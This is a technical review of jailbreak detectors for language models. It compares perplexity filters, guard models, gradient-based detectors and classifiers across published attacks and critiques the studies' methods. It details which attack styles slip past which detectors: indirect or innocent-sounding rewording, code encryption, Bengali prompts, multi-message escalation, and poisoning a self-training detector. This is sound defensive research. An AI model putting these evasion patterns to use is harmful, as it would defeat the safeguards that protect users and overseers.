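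Q is the number of points on the scale, and ε is the error from having a limited number of examples. On the 101-point scale, a model error of 0.1 alone would allow the score to be off by 10 points. Nobody can measure the model error without already knowing the correct scores, so the theorem helps explain why the examples work but doesn't guarantee a particular detection rate. The grader's ability still matters. With the older Vicuna-13B on a scale of 0 to 9, the average pass rate was 18.5%.

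### Training classifiers from written rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a more resource-intensive approach to a narrower problem, stopping universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a field. The paper focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps.

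They began with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out which kinds of content to permit and which to restrict. The training data came from these rules in several stages:

1. A model that had been trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote questions for each category, together with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Programs translated and paraphrased the examples and put known jailbreak techniques around them.
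3. A language model generated further attacks, including ones that run over several messages.
4. Sharma and colleagues added a large pool of ordinary harmless text and fine-tuned two classifiers on the result.

One classifier checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the protected model writes it and can stop it partway through. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate new examples instead of waiting for people to collect and label real attacks. The permitted categories matter as much as the restricted ones because they provide harmless examples close to the boundary.

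To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed answers to all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give. When full detail was required, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their attempts.

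This is unusually strong evidence because people with time and a financial incentive tried to beat the system and adapted to its responses. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. That would make it unusable, and its strictness must have made the attackers' task harder.

Sharma and colleagues then expanded the harmless rules, adjusted the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers to detect questions about chemical weapons. The new system refused about 19 more of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The system also blocked more than 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts of kinds not used in training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

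The two main results therefore come from different systems. People attacked the strict prototype for thousands of hours, while the usable version faced only automated tests. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's original rules, the benign refusal rate on real traffic was about 1.74%. That system also did better than the prototype on a sample of the participants' attacks, though nobody had designed those attacks to beat it. Anthropic published a successor in 2026.

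The attacks that came closest to succeeding mostly avoided well-known jailbreak techniques. Some participants reworded harmful questions to sound innocent, and others asked for very long answers, which scored points with the automatic grader because of their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of the highest-scoring answers were much less useful than an unprotected model's would have been.

### Disagreement about what counts as harm

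Unlike a perplexity filter, a semantic detector needs a definition of harm, and there is no standard one. Even people working from the same instructions disagree. Rao and colleagues asked three annotators to judge every prompt in WildGuard's test set. The annotators' agreement on whether a prompt was harmful had a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, two annotators would agree on about 78% of prompts at that kappa.

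Rao and colleagues labelled each prompt with the annotators' majority verdict and removed prompts on which no two annotators agreed. A detector can still lose points when its output matches a reasonable minority verdict, so small differences between the top-ranked detectors don't mean much.

Datasets can also differ in which prompts they label safe. The version of ARBITER trained on WildGuard's data blocked 6% of the prompts labeled safe in WildGuard's test set, but 38% of those labeled safe in AEGIS2.0. Some of the blocked AEGIS2.0 prompts may be mistakes on unfamiliar text. Others may be prompts that the two datasets would label differently, in which case the detector was applying the policy it had learned.

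A service's definition of harm may also be narrower or broader than the one its detector learned. Zhang and colleagues tested SelfGrader under an intentionally strict policy that required it to block all medical questions. They added medical advice to the restricted topics and supplied new sample questions. SelfGrader then blocked 94% of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, up from 0.4% before the change. It still blocked 1.4% of harmless everyday instructions, the same as before. SelfGrader is therefore easy to adapt, but a careless choice of examples could make it block a whole subject.

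Guard models differ widely in the mistakes they make. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them and found that some, including Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma series, wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content.

### Alarming words and indirect requests

A detector trained on labelled prompts may learn to react to particular words instead of the meaning. If most training examples with the word "kill" are harmful, the detector may treat the word itself as evidence of harm. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured this effect with NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. The guard model Granite blocked 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. ShieldGemma and the paper's own detector, LLaDA-Guard, blocked none. But ShieldGemma blocked a lot of safe content in *TRACE*, so a perfect result on NotInject doesn't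 show that a detector avoids false alarms in general.

The same shortcut can make a detector miss harmful requests that contain no alarming words. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests and prepared three versions of each, which asked for the same thing indirectly, directly or bluntly. Human annotators and language models checked that the intent stayed the same. Karne set each detector's threshold so that it blocked 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real users:

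| Guard model | Indirect requests blocked | Direct requests blocked | Blunt requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

The protected model, Gemma-4-31B, had the same weakness. It answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones, so the detectors did worst on the version that the model answered most often. To check whether the indirect requests were simply milder ones that deserved an answer, Karne had two automatic graders compare the answers with the original requests. Both found a harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one.

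These results weaken the main argument for semantic detectors, that they respond to the request however the user words it. To look for the cause inside Qwen3Guard, Karne measured the average difference in its internal activity between indirect and blunt requests. He then added this difference to the model's activity while it processed indirect requests, without changing their text. Among the indirect requests that Gemma had answered, the share Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect, while a difference calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. Bluntness alone can therefore lead this model to flag a request as unsafe, although one experiment on one guard doesn't establish how common the problem is.

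Karne also tried to remove the shortcut by fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on different examples. The second column covers held-out indirect requests that Gemma answered:

| Added training examples | Indirect harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless requests blocked | Safe XSTest prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
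| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

All but the first row also include harmless training prompts. When only the harmful examples were indirect, the guard learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. Adding harmless examples with the same range of wordings mostly corrected this. The version in the last row was also penalized during training for changing the scores of harmless prompts, which may partly explain its lower false alarm rate on XSTest. But it caught 23% of persuasive attacks, compared with 36% for the version above it.

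Training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones can also make a guard less effective when the training data doesn't balance them. Karne added 1,350 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts to the training data for the version trained on harmful requests in their original wording, and its detection rate on indirect requests fell from 42% to 4%. Many of the added prompts were indirect, so the guard apparently learned that indirect requests are safe. WildGuard's training set counters this kind of shortcut by using the same jailbreak tactics in nearly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but WildGuard still missed almost half of the indirect requests in Karne's first test.

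## Which attacks each kind of detector misses

Zhang and colleagues ran perplexity, semantic and gradient-based detectors on the same attack prompts and found that the differences in what they caught only partly matched expectations. In principle, perplexity filters should catch gibberish, semantic detectors should catch readable requests for something harmful, and gradient-based detectors should catch prompts that work against the model's safety training. Papers that introduce a detector often can't confirm this pattern, because each tends to use its own attacks.

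### The same attacks against one model

The protected model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attacks were 1,000 human-written jailbreak prompts, 100 prompts each from GCG, AutoDAN and DrAttack, MultiJail's 315 Bengali requests, and 600 queries from ActorAttack. The table gives pass rates in percent, so lower is better. For guard models that can also check answers, the figures are for the version that checks only the prompt:

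| Detector | Human-written | GCG | AutoDAN | DrAttack | Bengali | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100 | 62 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GradSafe | 61 | 78 | 5 | 42 | 92 | 99 |
| Gradient Cuff | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| Prompt Guard | 0 | 8 | 42 | 94 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama Guard | 56 | 38 | 47 | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| WildGuard | 3 | 2 | 2 | 50 | 81 | 96 |
| GuardReasoner | 1 | 0 | 1 | 36 | 34 | 73 |
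| SelfGrader | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Small differences in the sets of 100 mean little, because a measured pass rate of 42%, for example, is compatible with a true rate of about 33% to 52%. The ActorAttack column has further problems, discussed below.

The perplexity filter blocked 38 GCG prompts and nothing else. AutoDAN, DrAttack and the human-written prompts use ordinary words, so they would be expected to pass. It is more surprising that the Bengali prompts passed, because text in rare languages often has high perplexity. Wang and colleagues got the same pass rates on these attacks with a filter that scored prompts using Llama-2-7B. That model splits Bengali words into many small pieces, and the later pieces of a word are often easy to predict, which probably kept the average perplexity low.

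Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request in JailbreakBench, a standard collection, so a single oddly worded request could have made the filter less strict for every prompt. The result also depends on the suffixes, since some GCG suffixes are apparently much less strange than others. When GCG had targeted Vicuna-13B instead, Zhang and colleagues' perplexity filter let only 4% of the prompts through.

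WildGuard, a semantic detector, missed only 2 GCG prompts, far fewer than the perplexity filter, even though perplexity filters were designed to stop this attack. GCG leaves the harmful request in plain English at the start of the prompt, and a detector that recognises the request can probably ignore the gibberish after it. Llama Guard received the same requests but still missed 38 of the prompts. The most likely reason is that WildGuard's training data contained thousands of jailbreak prompts, while Llama Guard's consisted mostly of ordinary conversations.

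Other tests suggest that a disguise can confuse a guard model even when the prompt still contains the request. *DecipherGuard* (2025), which proposes a rival detector, reports that the detection rates of Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service fell by 24% to 37% when harmful prompts came with a jailbreak. When Zhang and colleagues tested prompts with emoji breaking up the words, Llama Guard's average pass rate over the six attack sets rose from 70% to 90%, while a version of SelfDefend stayed at about 43%.

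GradSafe doesn't fit this division either. It missed 78% of the GCG prompts but only 5% of the readable AutoDAN ones. It doesn't measure fluency, so the gap must have another cause. One of its two unsafe reference prompts is a role-play jailbreak, and AutoDAN builds its prompts from human-written role-plays, so their gradients may be similar. That can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe missed 61% of the human-written jailbreak prompts, many of which also use role-play. AutoDAN prompts vary less than human-written ones, so they may all get similar scores and fall on the same side of the threshold. GCG searches for suffixes that make an agreeing reply more likely, which could weaken or redirect the gradient that GradSafe measures. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations.

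Apart from SelfGrader, Gradient Cuff had the most even results. Its first step blocks any prompt that the protected model refuses in most of its sampled answers. Llama-3 refuses most of these attacks even without a detector, so much of Gradient Cuff's success here probably comes from the model's own safety training. Gradient Cuff also blocked about a quarter of harmless prompts in the same experiments, which makes its low pass rates less impressive.

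Prompt Guard focuses on the style of an attack, which is consistent with its opposite results on the human-written and Bengali prompts. It also missed 93% of TAP prompts in a separate test. TAP has a language model write a new scenario for each request, so its prompts probably share fewer stock phrases with the attacks in Prompt Guard's training data.

DrAttack and the Bengali requests were difficult for almost every semantic detector. A guard model trained mostly on English may not recognise harmful requests in Bengali. GuardReasoner missed far fewer of the Bengali requests than WildGuard did. Its written reasoning may have helped it interpret them, although the two detectors also differ in their underlying models and training data.

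### Blocked prompts that would have failed anyway

Pass rates don't show whether a detector blocks the prompts that would have worked. For the five single-message attacks, Zhang and colleagues also measured the percentage of prompts that drew a harmful answer:

| Attack | No detector | Perplexity filter | GradSafe | Gradient Cuff | Llama Guard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
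| GCG | 13 | 10 | 13 | 7.3 | 10 | 2 |
| AutoDAN | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| DrAttack | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

GradSafe prevented far fewer harmful answers than would be expected from its pass rates. Across the five sets, it blocked about 590 of the 1,615 prompts but prevented only 2 of the 117 harmful answers. Blocking the same share of each set at random would have prevented about 40.

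A plausible reason is that GradSafe should give its highest scores to the prompts that conflict most with the model's safety training, and the model is most likely to refuse those even without a detector. A jailbreak that works has presumably reduced this conflict, which would also lower its score. Karne found a similar pattern in guard models, which were worst at catching the indirect requests that the protected model answered most often.

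WildGuard reduced the number of harmful answers to human-written prompts from 78 to 4. But it blocked 50 DrAttack prompts and prevented only two of the ten harmful answers, and none of the 61 or so Bengali prompts it blocked would have succeeded. Gradient Cuff let through only 14% of GCG prompts, yet more than half of the harmful answers remained. Outside the human-written set, these comparisons are rough because at most 14 prompts per attack succeeded without a detector.

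### An audit in which a perplexity filter never fired

In August 2026, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy published *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of defences for models that people run on their own computers. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord. The prompts were fluent and used role-plays, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios instead of strange suffixes. The perplexity detector, which scored windows of ten tokens, flagged nothing in 3,000 records.

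The 3,000 records are the same 100 prompts repeated for six models and five thresholds. If no prompt exceeded the lowest threshold, none could have exceeded the other four. Repeating the test for each protected model also adds little information, unless the perplexity calculation changed with the model. The result is therefore closer to 0 detections in 100 than to 0 in 3,000, and 0 in 100 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%.

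Pratap and colleagues also didn't run the detector on GCG prompts, so their zero could have come from a programming error or from thresholds far too high for any text to exceed. The conclusion that perplexity filters miss fluent jailbreaks is still very likely right, because Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found the same thing with a filter that caught some GCG prompts.

Few of the missed prompts led to harmful answers. With no defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. Harmful answers made up 13.3% of the records without the filter and 11.5% with it. The detector never fired, so it can't have caused that drop. Pratap and colleagues mention that a separate rule based on token ratios filtered 803 records, which may account for some of the drop. Random variation in the models' answers must also play a part, since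 Gemma 4 went from no harmful answers to 5% when the filter was added.

### Attacks spread over several messages

Both Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested detectors on ActorAttack and on X-Teaming, in which language models plan a conversation and revise it according to the target's answers. X-Teaming was by far the most effective attack in either paper, with a success rate of 91% when there was no detector. The two papers' pass rates, in percent, often disagree:

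| Detector | ActorAttack: Zhang | ActorAttack: Wang | X-Teaming: Zhang | X-Teaming: Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GradSafe | 99 | 86 | – | 99 |
| Gradient Cuff | 0 | 65 | 1 | 71 |
| Prompt Guard | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama Guard | 100 | 97 | 81 | 100 |
| WildGuard | 96 | 76 | – | 98 |
| SelfDefend, asking about intent | 57 | 77 | 22 | 97 |
| GuardReasoner | 73 | 74 | 65 | 96 |

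The dashes mark tests that ran out of memory. Some disagreement about X-Teaming is natural, because it produces new prompts in every experiment. Disagreement about ActorAttack is harder to explain, because both papers took 600 fixed queries from the same dataset. Prompt Guard reads only the text, so it should give the same verdicts whichever model it protects. But Zhang and colleagues report that it let through none of the ActorAttack queries with Llama-3, 41% with Vicuna-13B and 100% with Qwen2.5-7B.

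The experiments must have differed, perhaps in how much of each conversation the detector received. Until someone explains the difference, the zeros in the ActorAttack column, including SelfGrader's, deserve little weight. Wang and colleagues' figures are at least consistent with how Prompt Guard works, since ActorAttack's polite questions have none of the style it detects.

What should count as a miss is also debatable. An early question in an ActorAttack conversation may be harmless by itself, so a detector that lets it through has arguably classified it correctly. To block the question, the detector would have to treat its subject as suspicious, which would also affect ordinary users who are curious about it. A fairer test would give the detector the whole conversation and check whether it flags the attack before the model gives a harmful answer.

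Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor on attacks that split a harmful request across four messages. The monitor scored the conversation after each message and kept a running total, much as Alshaalan and Rodrigues's detector does for tokens. It raised an alarm in only 14% of 6,000 conversations and missed 88% of the 2,526 attacks that succeeded. Half of the tests used a keyword scorer and half used a language model, but the paper reports them together, so the language model may have done better than the average.

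Xin and colleagues got much better results on Crescendo, which also moves gradually towards a harmful aim. Llama Guard caught about 95% of these attacks on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and GradSafe caught 97%. Xin and colleagues suggest that the final conversation is still recognisably harmful, even if it begins innocently. Sheta and Masoudi's extension of GradSafe did worse than chance on Crescendo, and the results may differ because it read only the user's messages.

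### How far other comparisons agree

Zhang and colleagues wanted to show that SelfGrader outperforms other detectors, which gives them less reason to get the best results from the others. They also ran the detectors at fixed thresholds, whereas Karne adjusted each one to the same benign refusal rate. At a lower threshold, GradSafe might catch more GCG prompts but also block more harmless prompts.

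Wang and colleagues' paper offers less independent support than it seems to. On the five single-message attacks, almost all its pass rates for detectors that check only the prompt are within a few points of Zhang and colleagues', and many are identical. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues copied Wang's setup and may have reused the attack prompts. The agreement shows that these measurements are repeatable, but not that the pattern would hold for other attacks. Five of the six people who wrote Wang's paper had also developed SelfDefend, one of the detectors it compares, although SelfDefend didn't come first in either pass rate or attack success.

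Xin and colleagues proposed no detector of their own, so theirs is the most useful check. They combined five collections of harmful requests, removed near-duplicates, and paired each of the remaining 417 with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They then generated attacks with ten methods. The table shows the percentage of prompts that got past the input check for eight of these methods, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, served as a detector without special training:

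| Attack | GradSafe | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 3 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| TAP | 22 | 35 | 29 | 4 |
| PAIR | 25 | 43 | 33 | 11 |
| AutoDAN | 92 | 46 | 39 | 4 |
| DrAttack | 92 | 43 | 39 | 3 |
| ReNeLLM | 97 | 58 | 11 | 9 |
| Suffix from random search | 100 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeChameleon | 100 | 95 | 44 | 2 |

ReNeLLM rewords a request and places it in a scenario, and CodeChameleon encrypts the request within a programming task. OpenAI's moderation service missed nearly all the CodeChameleon prompts, presumably because encryption removes the words it would flag. A model that can work out what the program does is more likely to detect these prompts, which would explain why o3 did better.

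GradSafe was again weak on optimised suffixes. It missed every prompt in the random-search attack, while Llama Guard missed 1%. But GradSafe caught 97% of AdvPrompter's readable suffixes and 97% of plain harmful requests with no attack, so its misses come from how an attack changes the prompt rather than from the underlying requests. Xin and colleagues attribute GradSafe's failures to its reliance on a meaningful question followed by "Sure", a pairing that some attack formats disrupt.

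On one model, Xin and colleagues found that 92% of AutoDAN prompts passed GradSafe, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that 5% did on a closely related model. A clerical error may explain part of the difference. In Xin and colleagues' table, GradSafe's detection rate on that model is the same for AutoDAN and DrAttack, and so are the Llama Guard and Prompt Guard results, to two decimal places, for both prompts and answers. On the other four open models, GradSafe missed between 8% and 57% of AutoDAN prompts. It can evidently catch readable attacks, but Zhang and colleagues' 5% looks like a favourable case.

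Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one detector can catch nearly every attack they tried. Counting Prompt Guard would make this easy to satisfy, because it blocked almost all the attacks but also all 417 harmless prompts. The results for o3 are better evidence, since it missed at most 11% of any attack in the table and blocked 14% of the harmless prompts.

### Old attacks and repeated prompts

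Most of these attacks date from 2023 and 2024. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that some attacks in its collection are several years old and may have worked better on the models of their time. It also warns that prompts tuned to one model don't always transfer to others. Developers have also had years to train detectors on published examples, so detectors may do worse on unpublished attacks.

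*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found a drop of this kind in guard models' accuracy, from 91% on the public prompts in JailbreakBench to 24% on newly written ones. The new prompts put a harmful aim in a plausible professional setting, such as a chemical safety audit, and avoided explicit terms. Because they were both new and indirectly worded, the test can't separate the two effects. Some may also be too mild to count as attacks. One asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which could easily be an innocent question.

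A test can also contain many prompts but cover few requests. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examined the attack data released with *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. In one set of suffix attacks, every prompt contained the same request and only the suffix changed. A semantic detector could block or miss the whole set, depending on whether it recognised that request. *Beyond AUROC* therefore combined the suffixes with 850 different requests, and also tested the requests with no suffix to separate the effect of the attack from that of the request.

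## What each detector costs and whether it works on another model

A company that builds a product on a commercial model usually sees only the model's input and output text. It can still use a perplexity filter, because any language model that reveals token probabilities can score the prompt, or a guard model such as Llama Guard, which needs only the prompt. It can't use GradSafe, which needs gradients for the protected model's parameters, or Gradient Cuff, which has to shift the model's token embeddings.

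Gradient-based detectors are therefore an option mainly for people who run open models themselves and for developers of closed models. SelfGrader requires less access than these detectors, but it still needs the grader's token probabilities. If those aren't available from the protected model, another model can do the grading.

### Delay and memory

Zhang and colleagues measured the delay and extra memory that each detector added on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With no detector, the model took 0.86 seconds:

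| Detector | Access to the protected model | Added delay (seconds) | Extra memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | None | 0.20 | 21.5 |
| Llama Guard | None | 0.71 | 22.2 |
| SelfGrader | Token probabilities | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| GradSafe | Parameter gradients | 3.2 | 50.6 |
| WildGuard | None | 4.8 | 22.7 |
| Prompt Guard | None | 10.3 | 1.1 |
| GuardReasoner | None | 11.9 | 15.3 |
| Token Highlighter | Embedding gradients | 27.8 | 29.3 |
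| Gradient Cuff | Embeddings | 39.8 | 1.8 |

The perplexity filter needs so much memory only because it loads a second model, Llama-2-7B, to score the prompts. In *Gradient Cuff*, Hu, Chen and Ho used the protected model to score them instead, which added 0.03 seconds and no memory on Vicuna-7B. SelfGrader saves memory in the same way. GradSafe also uses the protected model, but it has to store gradients and the intermediate results from the model's layers needed to calculate them. It ran out of memory on the other three models that Zhang and colleagues tested on graphics processors with 48 GB each.

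These delays are approximate. WildGuard reads only the prompt, so its delay shouldn't depend much on which model it protects, yet it took 4.8 seconds in the Llama-3 experiment and 1.0 second in the Qwen2.5-7B one. Prompt Guard's 10.3 seconds is also hard to explain for a model with 86 million parameters. Wang and colleagues, who used faster processors, found its delay negligible. Gradient Cuff and GuardReasoner were also the slowest detectors in their experiment, but GuardReasoner was the slower of the two.

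*Gradient Cuff* reports much shorter delays than Zhang and colleagues do. Its main text gives the increase in running time for ten times as many queries as "1.3×", which means 130% extra, not 30%. The appendix shows that the time rose from 0.42 to 0.97 seconds on Llama-2-7B-Chat. These figures cover only prompts that the detector blocks in its first step. If a prompt goes on to the second step, the detector needs 110 queries, which took 11.2 times as long as an ordinary answer even with batching. Harmless prompts nearly always reach the second step, so ordinary users would wait longest.

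The full 110 queries therefore took about 4.7 seconds, an added delay of 4.3 seconds, still far below 39.8 seconds. Different processors and longer prompts may explain some of the gap, but batch size probably matters too. Batching saves time by processing many copies of a prompt at once, but all of them have to fit in memory. Hu, Chen and Ho's version used about 16 GB more memory than the undefended model, while Zhang and colleagues' version used 1.8 GB more, which suggests that its batches were much smaller.

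Gradient Cuff also gets slower when the protected model writes longer answers or takes longer to generate them, because it has to collect many of them. Its delay was 81 seconds on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model and 74 seconds on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Llama Guard took about 0.4 seconds with either model.

A delay matters less if the detector runs while the model is writing its answer, as SelfDefend is designed to do. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested this arrangement for encrypted inference, in which a service processes a prompt without being able to read it. Llama Guard, GradSafe and JBShield each finished on a second processor before the model had written its 200-token answer, so none of them delayed the user. But the service still pays for the computation, and GradSafe needed about 110 GB of extra memory in this setting. The protected model also does work on prompts that are then blocked, which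 checking first would avoid.

### The same detector on other models

A perplexity filter that uses its own scoring model gives a prompt the same score regardless of which model the filter protects. But Zhang and colleagues found that the filter let through 62% of the GCG prompts aimed at Llama-3 and only 4% of those aimed at Vicuna-13B. The two sets of prompts differed because GCG searched for new suffixes for each target. The threshold is unlikely to explain the gap, since Zhang and colleagues followed the setup of Wang and colleagues, who scored prompts with Llama-2-7B and used one fixed threshold for both models.

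The models' vocabularies may explain why the Vicuna suffixes were easier to catch, though neither paper tests this. Vicuna-13B shares its vocabulary with Llama-2-7B, so the filter scores mostly the same strange tokens that GCG chose. Llama-3 has a larger vocabulary, and Llama-2-7B would split many Llama-3 tokens into smaller pieces. This would lower the average perplexity, as splitting probably did for the Bengali prompts.

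A guard model's miss rate can also change when attacks are written for a different model. Llama Guard let through 56% of the human-written jailbreak prompts on all four models, because the prompts were the same each time. But it let through 47% of the AutoDAN prompts written for Llama-3 and 75% of those written for Vicuna. Missed prompts also succeed more often on a weaker model. With Llama Guard in place, AutoDAN succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama-3 and 47% of requests to Vicuna.

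The Qwen results are less informative about new attacks. The perplexity filter let through 62% of GCG prompts on both Qwen models, the same as on Llama-3, and Prompt Guard's pass rates for GCG, AutoDAN and DrAttack were also the same on all three models. Zhang and colleagues describe these attacks as specific to each target, but the matching figures suggest that they reused the Llama-3 prompts. If so, attacks built for Qwen might get past the detectors more often.

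Gradient Cuff varied far more than the text-only detectors. All figures are percentages, and the last row averages four sets of harmless prompts:

| Gradient Cuff | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG prompts let through | 14 | 8 | 12 | 100 |
| AutoDAN prompts let through | 3 | 78 | 24 | 100 |
| DrAttack prompts let through | 6 | 13 | 52 | 100 |
| Bengali prompts let through | 16 | 2 | 88 | 100 |
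| Harmless prompts blocked | 25.2 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Gradient Cuff blocked nothing on Qwen3.5. The undefended model gave harmful answers to at most 0.33% of the prompts in any attack set, so it presumably refused most of them. Gradient Cuff's first step should have blocked every prompt that the model usually refuses. A badly chosen threshold can't explain the failure, because the threshold affects only the second step.

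More likely, the detector didn't recognise the refusals. The keyword test in *Gradient Cuff* looks only for a few English phrases. If none of a model's answers contains one, the refusal loss is 1 for every prompt, before and after each shift, so the slope is always zero and nothing gets blocked. Qwen3.5 may word its refusals differently, or it may answer attacks safely without refusing outright. It might also write out its reasoning first, and a limit on answer length could then cut off the refusal. Zhang and colleagues don't list the keywords or the length limit they used, so the cause remains uncertain.

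Thresholds may explain more of the differences between the other models. Operators are meant to set Gradient Cuff's threshold separately for each model. Zhang and colleagues don't report their thresholds, but benign refusal rates from 0.9% to 25.2% suggest they didn't calibrate the detector for each model, or that the calibration didn't carry over to their test prompts.

A detector's results depend on the setup even when the model stays the same. On Llama-3, Zhang and colleagues found that Gradient Cuff blocked 24.1% of the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. Wang and colleagues found 8.3% with the same model and instructions.

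Hu, Chen and Ho also tried Gradient Cuff on Qwen2-7B. With the detector, the refusal rate rose from 76% to 97% for GCG prompts transferred from Vicuna and from 3% to 100% for Base64 prompts. On Google's Gemma-7B, it rose from 89% to 91% for the GCG prompts and from 1% to 66% for the Base64 prompts. The method can work outside the Llama family, but they tested only two attacks on these models and did not report how often the models refused benign prompts.

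On Qwen3.5, Token Highlighter let through every attack but blocked 99% of harmless prompts, which makes even less sense than Gradient Cuff's results. The cause is probably an error in the experiment or in how blocked prompts were counted, so the result is weak evidence about the method.

SelfGrader also depends on the protected model when that model does the grading. It let through no attacks on either Qwen model but 55% of the human-written ones on Vicuna, an older and weaker grader. Using GuardReasoner as the grader for Vicuna reduced the average pass rate from 18.5% to 12.0%. But it also raised the extra memory from 2.8 GB to 15.7 GB and the pass rate for ActorAttack from 11% to 53%.

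The work needed to move a detector to a new model depends on the detector. A guard model can stay as it is, though its operator should test it on attacks aimed at the new model. With GradSafe, the operator has to recalculate the reference gradients and choose the slices again, which takes only a few prompts but requires a model with safety training. With Gradient Cuff, the operator has to set a new threshold using a collection of harmless prompts and check that the keywords match the new model's refusals.

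### Keeping up with new attacks

A detector can also become outdated even if the model it protects doesn't change. To measure this, Piet, Chow and colleagues (*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, 2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, and most of the jailbreak prompts from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users shared and voted on jailbreak templates.

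The website showed how popular the templates were but not how often people used them, so Piet and colleagues simulated how people used them. For each day, they drew ten templates at random. Half the draws favoured templates with the most votes, to represent novices, and half favoured templates that were gaining votes fastest, to represent experienced users. They combined each template with a different harmful request so that a detector couldn't just memorise the requests.

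One detector was a Llama model with three billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify prompts using labelled data from the first month. When it was not updated, the share of jailbreak prompts it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

The usual remedy would be to have people label new prompts every week and retrain the detector on them. Piet and colleagues tried a cheaper method: the detector labels each week's prompts itself and trains on those labels. When each version refused 0.1% of benign prompts, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of jailbreak prompts over the whole period. The self-trained detector caught 99.7%, as many as a version that received correct labels every week.

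This works because a new jailbreak prompt often resembles older ones closely enough for the current detector to recognise it, and training on that prompt helps the detector recognise the next variation. If the detector starts out too weak, it trains on its own mistakes. When it started with only one week of labelled data, it could not reach a benign refusal rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreak prompts with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly retraining, compared with 99.8% on either schedule when it was retrained on correct labels.

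The full method retrains the detector on all the data collected so far, so each round takes more computing power than the last. To save computing power, Piet and colleagues tried retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about. At a benign refusal rate of 1%, detection fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector that was never retrained.

The data probably makes gradual change look more typical than it is. About three quarters of the jailbreak prompts come from 76 templates, and vote totals on a website build up slowly, so the same templates keep reappearing. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector. An attacker who did could send many prompts that the detector misses, which would train it to treat them as harmless.

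The detector did badly on attacks unlike those it was trained on. Among prompts that drew a harmful answer, it caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% from AutoDAN. To catch such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor. When the protected model gives a harmful answer, a language model separates the prompt's jailbreak template from its request. The monitor then combines the template with each of ten other harmful requests and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

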